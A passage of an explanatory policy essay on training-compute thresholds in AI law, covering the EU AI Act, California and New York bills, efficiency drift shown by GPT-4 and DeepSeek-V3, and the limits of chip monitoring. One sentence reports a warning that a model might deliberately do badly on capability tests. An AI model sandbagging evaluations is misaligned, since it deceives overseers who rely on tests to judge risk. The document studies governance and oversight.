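| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Legislature | New legislation | Takes effect in January 2027 |

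President Biden's order required developers above the threshold to notify the government, report how they protected their models and share the results of safety tests. It also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Secretary of Commerce was to update the technical conditions regularly, after consulting other departments. Heim and Koessler thought an official should check at least every couple of months whether the number needed changing. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts that President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. The first legal threshold for training compute had lasted less than 15 months, which left little time to find out whether regular updates would work, and it ended for reasons unrelated to algorithms.

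California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed also required the computing to cost more than $100 million, and it covered some modified models at 3 × 10^25 operations if the extra training cost over $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold but reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislature first combined 10^26 with a $100 million cost test, then amended its law to use California's revenue figure.

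The European law is the best test of an adjustable threshold because it has been in force the longest and requires the Commission to keep the threshold up to date. The Commission can do this by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites this procedure as an example of how regulators could revise a threshold quickly.

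Revision of the EU threshold has been slow so far. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, the review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. As of 27 July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

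The delay has some justification, because companies need to know which rules they will face before they begin an expensive training run, and a threshold that changes every few months makes that harder. But the record is evidence that the power to revise a threshold is not enough to keep it current. The Commission had that power and a duty to use it, and governments were asking it to raise the threshold, as computer manufacturers had asked for higher American export limits in the 1990s. Two years after the Act came into force, the threshold had not changed.

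### Reasons to lower it and reasons to raise it

Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on whether it is meant to mark a fixed capability or pick out the most advanced models. Suppose a regulator starts from 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a threshold tied to that capability would fall to about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP after four years. A threshold tied to the largest training runs, which have been growing about fourfold a year, would rise to about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP. These thresholds would differ by a factor of more than 20,000, so a single threshold could not serve both purposes.

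Heim and Koessler give another reason to raise the threshold. As efficiency improves, more startups and academics can train models with a given ability, so the rules may burden many developers with little money, and the regulator has more models to check. Efficiency gains are therefore a reason both to lower the threshold and to raise it, which they call a possible regulatory dilemma. But only cheaper chips help a startup afford a run of 10^25 operations, so algorithmic progress adds to the burden mainly when a regulator lowers the threshold to keep covering a capability that is getting cheaper to train.

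They also expect a precautionary threshold to rise as regulators examine models of a given size and find them harmless. This is a good reason to raise a threshold, but only if someone has examined the models.

The AI Act's wording suggests that its threshold should follow the frontier. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler reason that the drafters would have named a date if they had meant the most advanced models at a particular time. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) supports this reading, stating that updates are meant to ensure the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models." On this reading, the threshold should have risen. But the Act also lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to change the threshold, without specifying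 whether they should raise or lower it.

### GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3

The European threshold has proved too low for some models and too high for others. OpenAI has never published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, but Epoch AI estimates that it used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model, released in December 2024, for anyone to work out a rough figure. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of one) in the training text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

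6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the compute set as the threshold in the EU AI Act, and about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. Yet V3 did at least as well as GPT-4 on many standard tests. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 and DeepSeek reported 87.1% for V3 before post-training. The Act presumes systemic risk for a model like GPT-4 but not for V3.

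A sixfold fall in 21 months is a halving about every eight months. This happens to match the 2024 estimate from text prediction, but one pair of models can't establish a rate. The estimate for GPT-4 is uncertain, V3 was better than GPT-4 at some things, and a developer who wanted only to match GPT-4 might have needed less compute. The comparison does show roughly how much drift had happened by the end of 2024.

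The threshold was also bound to stop covering models as capable as GPT-4 quickly, because it was only a factor of two below GPT-4's training compute. A single doubling of algorithmic efficiency would erase that margin. Even at OpenAI's slow rate of one doubling every 16 months, that would have happened in July 2024, just before the Act came into force.

Over the same period, the threshold covered more and more models. When Heim and Koessler wrote in July 2024, one model available in the EU had officially crossed 10^25 FLOP, and a handful of others were estimated to have done so. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted over 30 models trained at GPT-4's scale. Bertuzzi expected tens more within months of April 2026. Developers were increasing training compute faster than the law was changing, so a threshold meant for a few exceptional models was on its way to covering ordinary products from large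 companies.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would ease the second problem but worsen the first. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that researchers led by Erben have recommended that figure, together with regular reviews. If V3's efficiency held at larger scale, a developer could train a model with 30 times V3's compute and still be under the new threshold. That would be like using GPT-4's methods in a training run 30 times the size of GPT-4's.

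Missing V3 did little harm if judged by the danger of models at that level, since few people now worry about a model only as capable as the original GPT-4. But in January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. R1 came close to the most advanced models of the day, yet its pre-training had used a third of the compute at which the presumption begins, so the threshold failed even if it was meant only to identify the most advanced models.

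The Act also lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this for ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 FLOP. The developer of a model above the threshold can also try to show that it poses no systemic risk. These provisions make the threshold less rigid, but they depend on officials to notice and investigate individual models, which an automatic threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

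### Other ways to draw the line

A legislature could replace the fixed number with a formula. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold tied to the training compute of the largest existing model, or set at a tenth of it. Such a rule would follow the frontier without official action and would have avoided most of the European delay. But it needs a reliable compute figure for the largest training run, which developers often keep secret. One company could raise the threshold for everyone by training an unusually large model, and a rival's model could then fall outside the rules without becoming any less capable. The formula would also stop covering known capabilities as they spread to smaller models.

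A training-cost threshold has some appeal because it directly protects developers with little money. California's legislature included one for that purpose in SB 1047, which covered a model only if it met both the compute test and the cost test. But as a measure of danger, cost goes out of date faster than compute. If chips keep improving at their recent rate and the operations needed for a capability fall threefold a year, the cost of training a model with that capability falls about 300-fold in four years. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would raise it, when it would need to fall to keep covering the same capability.

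Algorithmic efficiency gains don't affect company size, the extra test in California's current law. Revenue is easy to check, and a company with $500 million a year can afford to write a safety plan. But revenue doesn't measure what a developer's model can do, and a new laboratory might train a very capable model before it has sold much. Revenue therefore works better for deciding who should carry the heavier duties, which is roughly how California uses it, than for finding dangerous models.

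Effective compute is the most direct answer to the efficiency objection. A threshold in effective compute would count a developer's better algorithms as well as its operations, so V3 and GPT-4 would count as about equal. Heim and Koessler explain why nobody has put it into law. Someone has to choose a performance test to define "equal", and results vary with the test, the model's instructions and the stage of training. Before training begins, a developer can add up operations but only forecast performance. Outsiders would also need access to the model to check the developer's figure. Heim and Koessler think the measure currently suits companies' internal safety policies better than law. A regulator could still use rough estimates of it as evidence in a scheduled review.

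### Compute first, tests second

Most defenders of compute thresholds want to use them only as a first filter to select models for testing. Other laws use thresholds in a similar way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their risks, even though reaching that number does not itself make a platform dangerous.

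When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he raised doubts much like Hooker's about compute as a guide to risk. He asked whether to regulate models based on cost and computation or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors."

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay in the newsletter Transformer, answered him the following month. It argues that if governments drop the threshold and measure danger directly, they will have to test every new model. Because the tests are slow and expensive, this would hurt startups most, and regulators would spend time on thousands of models nobody had reason to fear. The essay proposes a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below that of the next generation, to be raised again if tests of the new models find nothing dangerous.

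This is a good reply to the claim that regulators should ignore compute, since they need some way to choose which models to test, and the alternatives are mostly harder to measure or available only after a model is in use. It's a weaker reply to the claim that thresholds go out of date. The Transformer essay is about dangers that appear first in the largest models, and a closing note leaves aside whether the threshold should later fall as those dangers reach smaller ones. DeepSeek's R1 also shows that a model can come close to the frontier with much less compute than its rivals. Hooker was right that a fixed threshold goes out of date quickly, but that is more a reason to revise the filter, and perhaps add a second one, than to abandon it.

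Evaluators can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. Small changes in a question's wording can change the result, and Heim and Koessler warn that a company, or even the model itself, might deliberately do badly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects tests as the main threshold because they can't cover every risk. If tests miss things, there's a case for setting the filter low and treating a clean result with some caution.

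### Ability gained after pre-training

How well the filter works also depends on which compute it counts. Heim and Koessler, who would count only pre-training, expected post-training to improve models steadily, but not enough for a model to catch up with one trained on orders of magnitude more compute. The early reasoning models tested this prediction. On some benchmarks, they improved about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. Heim and Koessler had allowed for gains of that size, but they are large gains for a legal threshold to miss.

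The EU and California count compute more broadly. A recital in the AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data in a model's total, and California's law includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Broader counting is more accurate but harder, because several companies may modify the same model one after another. It also helps only if the later training uses a lot of compute, and some of the most valuable improvements use very little.

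Heim and Koessler also suggest leaving a margin. A government worried about models trained with 10^26 FLOP could set the threshold at 10^25 to allow for post-training improvements that nobody has invented yet. Any margin for better pre-training algorithms would come on top of this. A legislature that wanted both would start with a very low threshold that covered many harmless models.

Computing used after training is a larger gap. A reasoning model can often do better on a hard problem by working on it for longer, but that extra computing doesn't count towards its training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the European threshold nor the revoked American one covers it. So two models with the same training compute can differ considerably in what they achieve for a user with a large budget. Regulators could require developers to test models with large amounts of computing, which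 would at least show what such a user could do. But Barnett points out that if a model becomes dangerous only when it uses a great deal of computing, people may need a large data centre to misuse it, and governments may already be monitoring those.

### How long monitoring can last

Barnett's 2026 paper considers a much stricter system, in which governments ban training above a threshold and keep all large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres. He lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to run it. Some are reversible. For instance, if someone finds a way to fool the monitoring equipment, inspectors can demand more access or have the chips switched off. He rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can withdraw a published method.

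For this reason he thinks that a ban lasting more than a few months would also need restrictions on research into more efficient training. Governments would have to track researchers and interview them about their work, and a country that refused to let inspectors into its military laboratories could continue the research in secret. The restrictions would also remove much of the original attraction of compute governance, which was that governments could monitor chips without restricting research.

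Better monitoring equipment may arrive too late to help. Ansari reviews 20 technical measures and finds that the ones an international treaty would need most are the least developed. One is a counter built into each chip to record how many operations it performs. Ansari cites an estimate that the counter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 2.4 × 10^22 after five and a half years and 1.5 × 10^21 after eight. At a typical rate of use, three H100 chips could perform the larger amount in a year, and one could perform the smaller amount in about two months.

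These figures leave out memory and assume that the trend continues, both of which may make them too pessimistic. But they suggest that by the time counters designed around today's thresholds were ready, those thresholds would no longer mark the capability governments had wanted to control. Lowering the thresholds to match would cover many ordinary users. Ansari quotes another researcher, Puri, who warns that doing so to block small dangerous systems "would significantly disrupt many non-nefarious academic and business AI use cases."

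Other trends also make monitoring harder. Researchers are getting better at training a model on computers in several places at once, so a large run may not always need one large building. Chip-making may become less concentrated, particularly if China succeeds in building its own industry. Ansari concludes that within a decade governments might lose the ability to detect the largest training runs if distributed training keeps improving. Barnett gives no date, but notes that most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, and that tracking new chips is much easier than finding ones already sold. Governments that want the option of a ban later would therefore do best to start recording new chips now.

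The laws in Europe, California and New York need much less than comprehensive monitoring, which Barnett accepts may not be relevant to a system based on company reports or legal liability. A ban on a dangerous capability fails if one hidden group trains a model that has it, but a reporting law can still be useful if it reaches the dozen or so companies with the largest budgets. Better algorithms won't make those companies hard to find, because they have offices, customers and very large electricity bills.
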